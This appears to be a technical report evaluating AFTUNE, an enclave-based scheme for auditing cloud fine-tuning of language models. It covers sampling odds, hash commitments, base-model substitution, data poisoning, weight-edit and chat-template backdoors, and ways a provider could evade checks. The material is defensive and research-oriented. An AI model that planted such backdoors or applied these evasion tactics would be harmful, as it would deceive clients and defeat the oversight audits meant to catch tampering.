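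For inference, AFTUNE treats each request as a single step and records only the forward pass. With four layers per block, the time for a request to Llama rose from 341 to 355 milliseconds, or 4 percent, and each request added 0.84 megabytes of records. Checking one block took 12.5 seconds. For Qwen3-14B, requests took 7 percent longer and added 0.88 megabytes each, and checking one block took 27 seconds. A million requests to Llama would produce about 840 gigabytes of records. A client can check only a tiny share of the answers it receives, because the enclave takes more than thirty times as long to check one block as the GPU takes to produce the whole answer.

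### The chance that a corrupt block escapes

Suppose *k* of the *N* blocks are corrupt and the client checks a fraction *π* of them, chosen at random. The first block it picks is clean with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*. If so, one clean block fewer remains, and the second pick is clean with probability (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1). Multiplying these fractions for all *πN* picks gives the probability that the client misses every corrupt block:

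P(evade) = C(*N* − *k*, *πN*) / C(*N*, *πN*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula divides the number of samples with no corrupt block by the total number of possible samples.

With *N* = 1,000 and *π* = 1 percent, the client checks ten blocks. If 100 blocks are corrupt, the provider escapes with probability

900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

so the client catches it about 65 percent of the time. If only one block is corrupt, the provider escapes with probability 990/1,000, and the client catches it 1 percent of the time. The table extends the example to other sampling rates.

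| Corrupt blocks out of 1,000 | 1% checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detecting a single corrupt block equals the sampling rate, however long the job is. When corruption is widespread, the chance depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the sampling rate. The 100,000-example job has 18,750 steps, which divide into about 18,750 blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps. If a tenth of the blocks are corrupt, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and they take 23 minutes at 48 seconds each. If only one block is corrupt, the client needs about 17,800 checks for the same chance, which would take one enclave ten days.

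An adversary that knows this will confine its changes to as few blocks as possible, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge is the best strategy against random sampling. This strategy suits a saboteur but not a provider that cheats to save computation.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues observe that a single unconstrained gradient update could, in theory, be enough for a successful attack. Their enclave therefore limits each step's effect by clipping every gradient's values to a narrow range before it updates the model. An attacker then has to interfere with many steps, any of which the enclave might check. In Ge and colleagues' system, the enclave measures the length of every gradient from the GPU, even at steps it does not recompute, and rejects any that exceeds the agreed limit.

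AFTUNE has no equivalent to this clipping, and adding one would be hard. In the other two designs, the enclave holds the model and applies every update, so it has access to each gradient. In AFTUNE, the provider applies the updates, and the enclave checks only the blocks that the client later chooses. A contract could require clipping, but the client could confirm it only in those blocks. AFTUNE's enclave therefore never slows down training, but it does not limit the changes an unchecked step can make to the model.

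The client can concentrate its checks on certain steps instead of sampling uniformly. Xia and colleagues tested whether training records can help choose those steps. They ranked steps by sudden changes in the reported loss and by the size of the parameter update, then drew more of their checks from the group with the most unusual values. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion parameters, that group included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

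On a smaller model, targeted sampling cut the audit time by 49 and 67 percent for two kinds of altered learning rate. For skipped updates that all fell outside the unusual group, it took 38 percent longer than uniform sampling to reach the same chance of detection. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks knowing where the altered steps were, but a real client would not know this. The provider also writes the records, so it could smooth them before committing to them. A client should therefore treat unusual records as a reason for extra checks and still draw some of its sample from the whole job.

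### Why the commitments come first

The formula assumes that the provider committed to its records before it knew which blocks the client would choose. If it knew beforehand which ten of 1,000 blocks the client would check, it could run those ten correctly, from starting values of its own choosing, and fill the other 990 with random numbers. All ten checks would succeed, although the provider had done only about 1 percent of the work.

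Xia and colleagues set out the order in detail. The provider finishes training and seals its records under one hash, and the auditor confirms receipt. Only then do they take a random number from drand, a public service that publishes a new one every few seconds. They hash this number together with the provider's commitment, and the result determines the sample. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a design for verifying scientific models, use the hash of the next block on a public ledger for the same purpose. AFTUNE lets the client draw random numbers on its own computer. That is enough when the client is the only one who needs convincing, while a public source also allows an outsider to confirm that nobody picked the sample by hand. (Xia and colleagues' own prototype used local random numbers.)

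An audit during training covers only blocks whose hashes the client already has. The provider can't change those, but it may learn something about later checks from the enclave's activity.

How much the GPU's operator can learn about upcoming checks depends on how the client chooses which steps to check. In Ge and colleagues' system, the enclave decides at random whether to check a step, and only after the GPU has submitted its result. The operator may notice that the previous step caused extra work in the enclave. But each decision is independent, so neither a recent check nor twenty steps without one changes the chance of a check at the next step.

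Fixing the number of checks spread over the job is less safe, because a provider that knows the total can count them. Nguyen and colleagues mention that their scheme is weaker if it reveals a fixed total of checks one epoch at a time. If the client makes ten checks in 1,000 blocks, the tenth falls near block 910 on average, and the provider can then corrupt the last 90 or so blocks without any risk of being caught.

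Even if the client chooses each block to check independently, the provider can see how often the client checks. A provider that sees checks on 1 percent of blocks knows that one corrupt block will probably go unnoticed. Waiting until training is over to run the checks, as Jin and colleagues recommend, also hides the rate.

Waiting requires more storage, because the provider must keep the files for every block until the client has chosen. For the 100,000-example job, that is about 20 terabytes. In SciCheck, the person who trains the model commits to one epoch at a time, keeps the parts selected for checking and deletes the rest. Nguyen and colleagues report that this needs 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint, though their models had at most 500,000 parameters. An early check can also stop a bad job before the client pays for the rest of it. If the provider cannot store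 everything, choosing blocks randomly and independently after each epoch is a reasonable second best.

### What an unchecked corruption leaves behind

Jin and colleagues accept that if the sample misses a corrupt block, that block remains corrupt. But they argue that its hashes are fixed and can serve as a starting point for checking the neighboring blocks, so any new attack on those remains detectable. They conclude that AFTUNE gives the same guarantees as auditing stored files.

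The checks on other blocks still work, but the comparison with stored files fails because those checks assume that each block's starting parameters are correct. Damage to one part of a stored file doesn't change the next part, whereas each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so later blocks inherit any corruption.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter *w* whose best value is 3, and each honest step moves *w* a tenth of the remaining distance to 3. Starting from 1, honest training gives 1.2, then 1.38, then 1.542. Suppose the provider instead records 5 after the second step and trains honestly from then on. The third step gives 4.8 and the fourth 4.62. An enclave that checks the third step loads 5, computes 4.8 and accepts the step. Only a check of the second step, from 1.2 to 5, would fail.

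The same happens in AFTUNE's grid. If the provider replaces the parameters of one layer group at the end of one step group, the block that should have produced them is corrupt. The provider can still compute every later block accurately from the altered values. The corruption may affect all the remaining training, but *k* is 1, so a client that checks 1 percent of the blocks has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Xia and colleagues make the same point about their own design and distinguish the steps that a check would reject from the later steps that only carry the damage forward.

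Later training may repair some of the damage. In the example, *w* gradually returns to 3, but recovery is much less certain in large models, and Asvadishirehjini and colleagues note that retraining does not always remove a backdoor completely. Changes can also have more effect if they come early. Ge and colleagues forged gradients to pull the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa toward a chosen target. A change of a given size moved the final model most when made 10 percent of the way through training for GPT-2 and 20 percent for RoBERTa. They were trying to undo the effect of privacy noise, so the best moment to plant a backdoor may be different, but the result is evidence against assuming that early corruption simply fades.

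Checking longer stretches makes the auditor more likely to catch a corrupt step. In ReplayAudit, the auditor starts at the last checkpoint before the chosen step and repeats every step through the chosen one. Choosing the corrupt step, or any later step before the next checkpoint, therefore exposes the corruption. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten random picks out of 200 steps have a 5 percent chance of catching a fault that only one step would reveal. If the corrupt step and the four after it would all reveal the fault, the chance is 22.8 percent. This method requires more recomputation, and the auditor must be allowed to see the weights.

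AFTUNE also repeats training from earlier checkpoints when it prepares a block, but this gives the client no extra protection. The provider repeats the training on its own GPU and can insert the same false parameters at the same point to make the result match the hash. Repeating the training would add protection only if the client also sent the intermediate blocks through the enclave, which amounts to checking more blocks.

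Jin and colleagues are still right that the client can run a second audit. The commitments do not expire, so if the model behaves strangely a year later, the client can choose new blocks and may find corruption that the first sample missed. This works only while the provider still has the files, so the contract should state how long the provider must keep them.

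## Why the base model's hash must be published first

A client that stores files with a cloud company can hash them before uploading, so it knows the correct hashes. In AFTUNE, the provider computes the hashes of the boundary states, so the client needs another reason to trust them.

### Tracing a block back to its anchors

Jin and colleagues find that reason in the links between neighboring blocks. Take the block that covers layers 5 to 8 over training steps 9 to 16. To recompute it, the enclave needs values that three other blocks produced:

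- the activations that enter layer 5, from the block for layers 1 to 4 over the same steps
- the gradients that arrive from layer 9, from the block for layers 9 to 12 over the same steps
- the parameters and optimizer state before step 9, from the block for layers 5 to 8 over steps 1 to 8

Each of those blocks has neighbors of its own. The activations lead down to the bottom layer, whose input is the client's data. The gradients lead up to the top layer, where training compares the model's output with the labels, the correct answers that the client also supplied. The parameters lead back to the first step and the base model. These end points are the trust anchors. The client can hash its own inputs and labels, and the provider has published the hash of the base model. (The optimizer state needs a starting value too, but AdamW's record normally starts at zero, so the client can compute that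 hash itself.)

The client can check every link between blocks without an enclave, because it only has to compare hashes it already holds. It needs sampling only to check the computation inside the blocks. Jin and colleagues also require the provider to submit together the hashes for all blocks that cover the same steps, because these blocks depend on one another in both directions through activations and gradients.

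### A wrong model that trains correctly

Agreement between neighbors is not enough without the anchors. In the earlier example, the model has a single parameter *w*, which moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 3 at every step. The contract names a base model with *w* = 1, so honest training gives 1.2, 1.38 and 1.542. The provider instead starts from an inferior model with *w* = 0 and trains it properly, which gives 0.3, 0.57 and 0.813. An enclave that checks the second step loads 0.3, computes 0.57 and accepts the result, as it would for every other step. Even if the client recomputed the entire job, it would find no error, because only the starting value is wrong. Only a comparison with the published hash exposes the substitution.

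The client has to make this comparison as a separate step, because AFTUNE's published pseudocode compares a block's starting parameters with the provider's own commitments, which would match in this case. In the Llama job, 8 of the 128 blocks begin at the first step. If the client checked the base hash only when its random sample included one of those blocks, six checks would have about a 33 percent chance of including one. The client receives the starting hashes along with the other commitments, so it can compare all of them with the published value before it uses an enclave.

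The client must be able to compare the published hash with what it receives. AFTUNE hashes the parameters of each layer separately, so a single hash of the whole model file would not match anything the client receives. The provider could instead publish the list of layer hashes, or one hash of that list. The number format and chunk size must also be the same in both cases, since the same weights saved in another format give a different hash.

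With LoRA, the client has more opportunities to detect a wrong base model. Training leaves the original weights unchanged, so every block contains base weights that the client can compare with the published hashes.

A provider may instead commit to the correct base model and swap it afterwards. In the example, the provider would submit the hash of 1 as the starting value and then record 0.3 after the first step. Only a check of that step would fail. In AFTUNE's grid, replacing the whole model at one point corrupts one block in each layer group, or 8 of the 128 blocks.

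Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching such a swap in the Llama job. Checking a random 20 percent of the blocks catches it 87.3 percent of the time with four layers per block, and 98 percent with two. If the provider replaces only three quarters of the layers, these chances fall to 79.6 and 94.9 percent.

To catch this kind of cheating more efficiently, they recommend checking one block from each group of steps. A complete swap corrupts every block over the steps where it happens, so the client can pick any of them. This takes 16 checks for the 128-block job, or about 13 minutes of enclave time. The 100,000-example job would need 2,344 checks, or about 31 hours on one enclave. The same number of random checks would catch the swap only about 66 percent of the time.

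However, the method is certain to work only if the provider swaps all the layers at once. A provider that expects this check could replace one layer group at a time over eight successive groups of steps. Each check would then have a one in eight chance of finding the corrupt block, and the overall chance of detection would drop to about 66 percent. The partly replaced model might train badly, but two versions of the same model may be similar enough for the attack to work.

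A smaller substitute is easier to catch because its parameters have the wrong dimensions. Jin and colleagues note that a check would reject it before comparing any numbers. This assumes the client knows the right dimensions, which companies often keep secret for proprietary models. If the provider uses the smaller model from the start, the client may again have to rely on the base hash alone. A weaker model of the same size would not reduce the cost of training, so the provider would need another motive, such as avoiding a license fee.

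### Before the provider knows the client

If the provider could choose the base hash after seeing the client's order, it could tailor the base model to that client. Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a medical assistant. The provider alters its base model to recommend one company's drug whenever the hospital's name appears, publishes the hash of the altered model, and trains from it faithfully. Every check would succeed, including the comparison with the base hash.

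Jin and colleagues therefore require the provider to publish the hash before any fine-tuning contract exists, when the provider has no particular client to target. Publishing it the day before the contract may be too late, because by then the two sides have usually negotiated, and the provider knows the client's name and purpose and may have seen some of its data. A cautious client would accept only a hash published before its first contact with the provider.

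Early publication does not protect against a backdoor that the provider built to work on everyone, or on a client it expected to sign as a customer. The provider could also publish hashes for many variants in advance and decide later which one to use. Each hash should therefore belong to one named version of the model, and the contract should state both the version and the hash.

### The same hash for every client

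A provider could satisfy the rule on timing by sending the hash privately to each prospective client, but it could then send client A the hash of its best model and client B the hash of a weaker one. Both audits would succeed because each client would check the training against the hash it had received, and neither client alone could discover that the hashes differed. If the hash is public, client B can see that its base model is not the advertised one.

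Guo and colleagues consider a similar attack in federated learning, in which the training coordinator sends different models to different participants to learn about their private data. In their system, the hash of the model the coordinator produced must match the hash of the model each participant received, so an auditor with all the records will notice a discrepancy. But AFTUNE's clients do not see one another's records, so they need a public hash to compare against.

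A page on the provider's website is a weak form of publication, because the provider can show different hashes to different visitors, or change the hash later and deny it. A public append-only log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them, makes both much harder. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) describes an established example called Certificate Transparency. Its logs store the certificates that identify websites, so a site's owner can look for certificates wrongly issued for that site.

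Such logs usually arrange their entries in a Merkle tree. A reader who has kept yesterday's root hash can request a short proof that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries. Readers can also compare root hashes to check that they all see the same log. The log establishes when each entry appeared and lets anyone who checks it notice conflicting entries, but it does not prevent a provider from entering a false hash or two hashes for the same version.

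The entry must also show who made it, which requires a digital signature. Developers of downloadable models already use signatures this way. An attack on the software company SolarWinds in 2020 led to the creation of Sigstore, a project that lets developers sign their code and records the details in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced a tool that does the same for AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF (2025), has specified a common format for model signatures, which works as follows:

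1. The developer hashes every file in the model's package, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and any datasets, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole package.
3. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks that the signature belongs to the expected developer.

NVIDIA signs its models in this format, and IBM tells users how to verify its Granite models. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), NVIDIA's model catalog and Google's Kaggle have integrated the format.

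These signatures are most useful to people who have the files. The client of a proprietary model can't recompute the hash, so it can learn from the signature only that the provider issued that value. The signature still helps in a dispute, because the provider cannot plausibly disown a hash it signed. Jin and colleagues suggest that providers could sign their training commitments too.

### Whether providers publish hashes today

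As of October 2026, no provider of proprietary models appears to publish hashes of its weights, though this is hard to confirm and some may give hashes to large customers privately. *Safety cases we can check together*, an undated LessWrong post, also states that frontier models lack the kind of identity that hashes give to software releases. A model could therefore change from one day to the next while keeping the same name. The post proposes that providers include a hash in the identifier of every version they deploy.

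AFTUNE's protection against a substituted base model depends on providers publishing the model's hash first, which they do not seem to do. Jin and colleagues tested only open models, whose weights a client can download and hash. The provider doesn't need to publish anything for those models, but the client must still download them from a trustworthy source.

Publishing a hash of a proprietary model would take little computation and would not reveal the weights. Providers may still choose not to, because a public hash would make unannounced updates visible and let anyone with a leaked copy confirm that it was genuine. If a provider has not published a hash, a client can ask for a signed one during negotiations and enter it in a public log. This establishes a date for the hash, but it does not show that other clients get the same model unless they log their hashes too.

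### What the hash leaves out

A hash identifies a file without describing what the file does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) credits Sadeghi and Stüble with making this point about program hashes in 2004. A published hash does not show that the hashed model is the one the provider advertised or gave to safety testers. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* warns that a provider could game the tests because model weights are opaque. If the base model contained a backdoor when the provider hashed it, the hash identifies the backdoored model.

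A hash of the weights also leaves out the other components that affect a model's answers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several, including adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior without altering the original weights. The table shows what kind of evidence could cover each component.

| Component | What a change can do | What could cover it |
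|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Give the model different input from the same text | A signed manifest, or a client that hashes the tokens itself |
| Prompt template and hidden instructions | Add instructions that the user never sees | A signed manifest, together with serving code that the client can verify |
| Adapter | Change behavior while the base weights stay the same | A separate hash |
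| Quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits | Give different answers from the original | A separate hash, and evidence of how the provider made the copy |
| Compiler and serving code | Change the computation or its result | An enclave measurement, or recomputation with other code |

AFTUNE covers some of these indirectly. If the client converts its examples to tokens and hashes the tokens, a provider that uses a different tokenizer will fail the checks at the model's first layer. The enclave also recomputes blocks with its own program, so it can detect a faulty compiler on the GPU side if the errors exceed the numerical tolerance. For inference, the client would have to know the exact input that reached the first layer, including any instructions the provider added.

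Such instructions have already caused a public incident. On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt that directs the replies of xAI's chatbot Grok on X, and Grok began posting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that the unauthorized change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change bypassed the company's review process. If xAI's account is correct, the weights stayed the same, so their hash would have too. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, but publication alone does not prove that Grok is running on the published version.

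*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm a change outside the weights can do. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. The researchers altered the templates of 18 open models so that a certain phrase in the user's message would trigger hidden instructions. When the phrase appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average, but otherwise they performed as usual. The altered files also passed the automated security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models.

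The attacker in this study only redistributes a model. A cloud provider could carry out the same attack more easily because it controls the template directly. A hash reveals the change only if it covers the template. The templates in the study came in the same file as the weights, so altering them would have changed a hash of the whole file but not AFTUNE's hashes of the parameters.

Even a hash of the whole file is less useful when people run quantized copies. Fogel and colleagues point out that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave it to volunteers to make the quantized files that most people use. The developer's signature does not cover those files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing both versions. This would show who vouches for the quantized copy, but not that it was made from the original. To show that, an enclave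 could do the conversion and sign the hashes of both files.

### Attaching test results to a hash

Publishing the weights would let anyone test the model, but a proprietary provider will not release them. An enclave can instead test the model for the client and sign a statement linking the result to the model's hash.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a system of this kind. To certify a model's accuracy, an enclave loads the model *M* and a test dataset *D*, hashes both, measures the accuracy *a* and produces

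Sign(h(*M*), h(*D*), *a*)

One of their models judged from photographs whether people were under 30, with an accuracy of 80.81 percent. A certificate for it would list this score with the hashes of the model and the test dataset, and the reader would not need to see the model or the dataset itself. Other enclaves in the system certify a model's fairness, its resistance to inputs designed to fool it, its training data, or that it produced a given answer. These certificates also contain the model's hash, so a reader can combine certificates for the same model. A certificate for the makeup of a training dataset, such as its ratio of men to women, contains only the dataset's hash. The training certificate contains both hashes, so it connects the dataset to the model. The enclave cannot judge the quality of the test dataset, but an independent body can vouch for it.

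The largest model in these tests took up 59 megabytes, while the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 16 gigabytes. Duddu and colleagues also ran the training itself inside an enclave, which AFTUNE is designed to avoid. Testing a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so the testing part of their approach should be easier to apply to large models, especially with GPU enclaves.

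Imamura describes how the method would work for a proprietary language model. The audit program and the server are public, and only the weights are secret:

1. The developer loads the weights into an enclave that runs the audit program. The program hashes the weights and runs a benchmark, for example on resistance to prompt injection, in which text from outside tricks a model into following it as an instruction.
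2. The enclave issues a signed report that contains the weight hash, the test settings and the score.
3. A client computes the expected measurement of the public audit program and checks the report against it.
4. When the model goes into service, the server runs in an enclave, hashes the weights that it has loaded and includes the result in its own report.
5. The client compares the two weight hashes. If they match, the score applies to the model that the server loaded.

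Step 4 is necessary because an enclave's measurement covers only what the enclave contains at launch, and a server normally loads the weights later. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in enclaves, solves the same problem by putting the expected weight hash into the measured software, along with code that checks the weights against it. A client that knows the published hash can then tell from the launch measurement which weights the server will accept.

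An audit report can serve any number of clients. Imamura notes that it needs no nonce because it describes a finished computation. The report stays valid until the hardware maker revokes the version of the platform that signed it, and then the developer must repeat the audit. The design is largely untested for language models. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code and does not evaluate model weights.

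A developer can also run many audits and show only the favorable ones. Imamura therefore advises clients to specify the tests they require. Even then, a good score covers only the tested cases, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably go unnoticed.

Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the audit, because someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its attestation key, and suggests cloud companies for the role. In AFTUNE's threat model, however, the cloud company is the adversary, so the audit would have to run on another company's machines. The provider would have to send its weights there in encrypted form, and it may refuse.

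A base model's certificate does not apply to the fine-tuned model, because training changes the weights and therefore the hash. AFTUNE's chain can connect the two hashes and show how training produced the final model. The client still needs a new audit of the final weights to find out whether the model resists prompt injection as well as the base model did.

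## Cheating during training

A provider that cheats during training can skip steps, replace the model partway through, poison the data or edit the parameters. The chance of catching it depends mainly on *k*, the smallest number of blocks it has to corrupt. Jin and colleagues calculate *k* for each method, assuming that the provider knows where the block boundaries are and packs its changes into as few blocks as possible.

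Their detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B come from the job on 2,048 examples. They do not state the total number of blocks, but every rate they give for blocks of 4 layers by 8 steps fits a total of 136. The 32 transformer layers make up 128 of these blocks, and the input and output layers, counted as two more layers, make up the other 8. The table shows their rates as numbers of blocks.

| Method | Corrupt blocks (*k*) | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
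|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the steps skipped | 68 | 7 of all 136 (5%) | 99.3% |
| A tenth of the examples poisoned | 2 | 27 of all 136 (20%) | 35.9% |
| A tenth of the examples poisoned, input blocks only | 2 | 13.6 of the 16 input blocks (10% of all 136) | 97.8% |
| A tenth of the parameters edited | 1 | 68 of all 136 (50%) | 50.0% |

### Skipping steps

The provider's gain is the computing it avoids. It might run fewer epochs, shorten the batches or leave out part of the dataset. If it skips a fraction *α* of the steps, then

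*k* = *αN*

where *N* is the total number of blocks. Skipping half of the steps corrupts 68 blocks. By the sampling formula given earlier, seven random checks miss all of them with probability 68/136 × 67/135 × … × 62/130, or about 0.7 percent.

This *k* is a minimum, which the provider reaches only by skipping consecutive steps. Sixteen consecutive steps can fill two step groups and corrupt 17 blocks. Skipping one step in each of the 16 groups saves the same amount of computing but corrupts all 136 blocks.

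Commitments do not prove that training took place, although Jin and colleagues write that they do. Their timings suggest how little work a provider would need to fake commitments. The Llama run took 62.8 seconds, and recording added about 13 more. A provider that filled its files with random numbers and hashed them would still have to do the recording but could skip the training, about five sixths of the work, and only recomputation would expose the fraud.

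Counting the commitments exposes a provider that sends none for the steps it skipped. If the provider invented everything, the first block the client checks will fail.

The mistake about commitments also affects Jin and colleagues' claim about false alarms. They put the false-alarm rate for skipped steps at zero because, they say, hash matching rejects invented records outright. But the hashes of invented records do match, so the client has to rely on the numerical comparison, which could in principle reject an honest block because of rounding. Random numbers are so far from the correct values, though, that the client can set a wide tolerance and still catch them.

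### Replacing the model partway

A provider that starts from the agreed base model can still switch to another one later. If it replaces a fraction *α* of the model's *L* layers at one step, and each block covers *B*_L layers, then

*k* = ⌈*αL* / *B*_L⌉

Replacing the whole Llama model corrupts nine blocks. These blocks contain evidence of the swap, because no training step could turn the old parameters into the new ones.

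The formula covers a swap for a model of the same size, which saves no computation. A provider that swaps models to save money would usually continue with a smaller one, such as a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a larger model. It must still give the client records of the large model for every remaining step, so it has to either submit the small model's records, which have the wrong dimensions, or invent records for the large one. Either way, a switch halfway through corrupts about 68 blocks, as many as skipping half of the steps, and a 5 percent check should catch it just as often. The low values of *k* therefore matter mostly when the provider has a motive other than saving computation.

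### Poisoning the data

Poisoned examples teach the model something the client did not ask for, such as a backdoor. The provider gains influence over the model, or payment from someone who wants that influence. If it replaces a fraction *α* of *M* examples, with *S*_b examples per batch and *B*_S steps per block, then

*k* = ⌈*αM* / (*S*_b × *B*_S)⌉

About 205 examples are poisoned, a tenth of the 2,048. Each block covers 128 examples (8 batches of 16), so the poisoned examples fit into two blocks. Only the blocks at the bottom of the model count, since the blocks above them process the poisoned values correctly.

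Uniform sampling is inefficient here because only 16 of the 136 blocks are input blocks, and checks on the other blocks cannot find the poison. A client that checks 27 random blocks has a 64.1 percent chance (109/136 × 108/135) of missing both corrupt blocks. Jin and colleagues recommend checking only input blocks, and report that doing so at a rate of 10 percent detects the poisoning 97.8 percent of the time.

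The published detection rate fits checking 10 percent of all 136 blocks, not 10 percent of the 16 input blocks. The latter would be only one or two checks, and two checks find the poison only 24 percent of the time. Ten percent of all blocks is 13.6 checks, enough to cover 85 percent of the input blocks and give a detection rate of 1 − 0.15², or 97.75 percent. Uniform sampling needed twice as many checks to reach 35.9 percent. But a client prepared to check 14 input blocks might as well check all 16, which takes about 13 minutes of enclave time and makes detection certain.

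In another example, Jin and colleagues use a share of the input blocks. An earlier backdoor experiment, P-Trojan, used 1,401 poisoned examples, which fill 22 blocks at four steps per block. Checking a tenth of the input blocks has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those 22 (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A client that uses these figures to set its sampling rate should use the number of blocks rather than the percentages.

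In a long job, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. With eight steps per block, 1,401 poisoned examples fit into 11 blocks if the provider uses each example once. The 100,000-example job has 2,344 input blocks, so the client would need to check about 560 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 11. Those checks would take a single enclave seven and a half hours.

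Some poisoning is easier to catch. If the first recorded input is the tokenized text and the client knows the order of the batches, the client can hash each batch and compare all the hashes with the provider's, without using an enclave. A careful provider would therefore commit to the genuine examples but run the model on different ones. Checking the block then shows that the recorded outputs do not follow from the recorded inputs. Deleting the poisoned examples after training doesn't help the provider, because the commitments remain.

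A client that checks only input blocks would miss an attack that changes only the labels, which enter at the top of the model. Jin and colleagues do not discuss this gap. A provider could leave every picture in an image dataset unchanged and swap the labels, and the bottom blocks would all be correct. With language models, the text serves as both input and label, so replacing a passage usually affects both ends, but a provider could still alter the labels alone. A client that fears poisoning should check the top blocks too. For the Llama job, that makes about 32 checks, or 26 minutes.

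### Editing the parameters

The provider can also write a backdoor directly into the weights, without training on poisoned data. The formula for *k* is the same as for replacing layers, except that *α* is the fraction of parameters the provider edits. A tenth of the parameters is equivalent to 3.4 layers, which fit into one group of four, so *k* = 1. Checking 68 of the 136 blocks then gives a 50 percent chance of detection. Reaching 95 percent takes 130 checks, or about 1.7 hours.

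The provider has to make the edit inside a training block, because if it changed the parameters between blocks, the hash at the end of one block would differ from the hash at the start of the next, and the client could see the mismatch in its own list. An edit made after the last step is outside every training block, so only a check of the model in service could reveal it.

Smaller blocks make an edit easier to catch if it is too large to fit in one block. With two layers per block, the same 3.4 layers occupy two blocks, and Jin and colleagues calculate that checking half of all blocks catches the edit 74.9 percent of the time. An edit to a single layer would still corrupt only one block, so the chance of catching it would stay at 50 percent.

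They also tested two published methods of planting a backdoor by editing weights. BadEdit ties the hidden behavior to trigger words, and Concept-ROT ties it to a whole topic, in this case computer science. Both edits changed layers 7 to 10 of Llama, which made up two blocks. The values in those blocks differed so much from the clean ones that a check of either block would have exposed the attack. But a client that checks a tenth of the job's roughly 272 blocks has only a 19 percent chance of checking at least one of the two. Whether a provider can make an edit small enough to pass as rounding error is a separate question.

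### Choices that a loose contract leaves to the provider

In AFTUNE's threat model, the client and the provider agree on the dataset, the model and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), but Jin and colleagues do not mention the order of the examples or the random seed. The seed is a number from which a program derives its random choices, so running the program again with the same seed repeats them. In fine-tuning, these choices include how to shuffle the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. If the contract doesn't fix the order and the seed, the provider can choose whatever suits it, and an enclave that repeats the work with those choices will find no error.

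In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a critique of an earlier auditing scheme, Fang, Jia and colleagues measured how much these choices can matter. They trained the same image model many times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the random selection of examples for each batch. For the smaller of their two models, the distance between two finished sets of weights was about 71, which is more than the distance of a single set from zero, about 55. Fine-tuning starts from a fixed base model, so the results should lie closer together, but the provider would still have many correct models to choose from.

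An attacker can harm a model by changing only the order of its training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues used this method to keep models from learning, and a single badly ordered epoch was sometimes enough to undo earlier progress. They also planted backdoors by selecting genuine examples whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. The models were much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, so it is uncertain how well these attacks work on a large language model. A client that accepts any order would have no evidence of the attack, because every example would be its own.

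Reordering does not let an attacker produce any model it likes. Fang and colleagues tested whether reordering could take a model from a different starting point to one particular set of final weights. They measured whether a training step on each example in the training set brought the model closer to those weights. None did, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Because a batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, they concluded that reordering was unlikely to reach the target. However, a saboteur could use any model with the hidden behavior, whatever its exact weights.

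An attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's starting values, even from someone who has the complete model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for a simple kind of network in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The network's first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the layer above. An honest trainer draws these numbers from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a different distribution that depends on a secret key, then trains correctly on the genuine data. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer by slightly changing an input. Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

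An audit by recomputation would find nothing wrong with such a model, because the provider performed every training step correctly. The proof does not cover fine-tuning language models, and most of the starting values in a fine-tuning job come from the base model, whose hash the provider has already published. The risk is limited to values that the provider draws for the job, such as LoRA's added matrices or a new output layer. Nobody seems to have shown a comparable attack through these values, but it is easy to rule out.

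Goldwasser and colleagues observe that a system for verifying training would have to control the randomness as well. The client could supply it, the trainer could prove that it drew the numbers honestly, or several servers could generate them together. For AFTUNE the first option is the simplest, and it could work as follows:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the base model, so that it cannot adapt the model to the client's choices.
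2. The client draws a random seed, shuffles its dataset and hashes every batch in order.
3. The client generates the starting values of any new parameters and hashes those too. If the model's dimensions are secret, an enclave can do this from the client's seed.
4. The contract lists the hashes, along with the seed for any random choices that the program makes during training.

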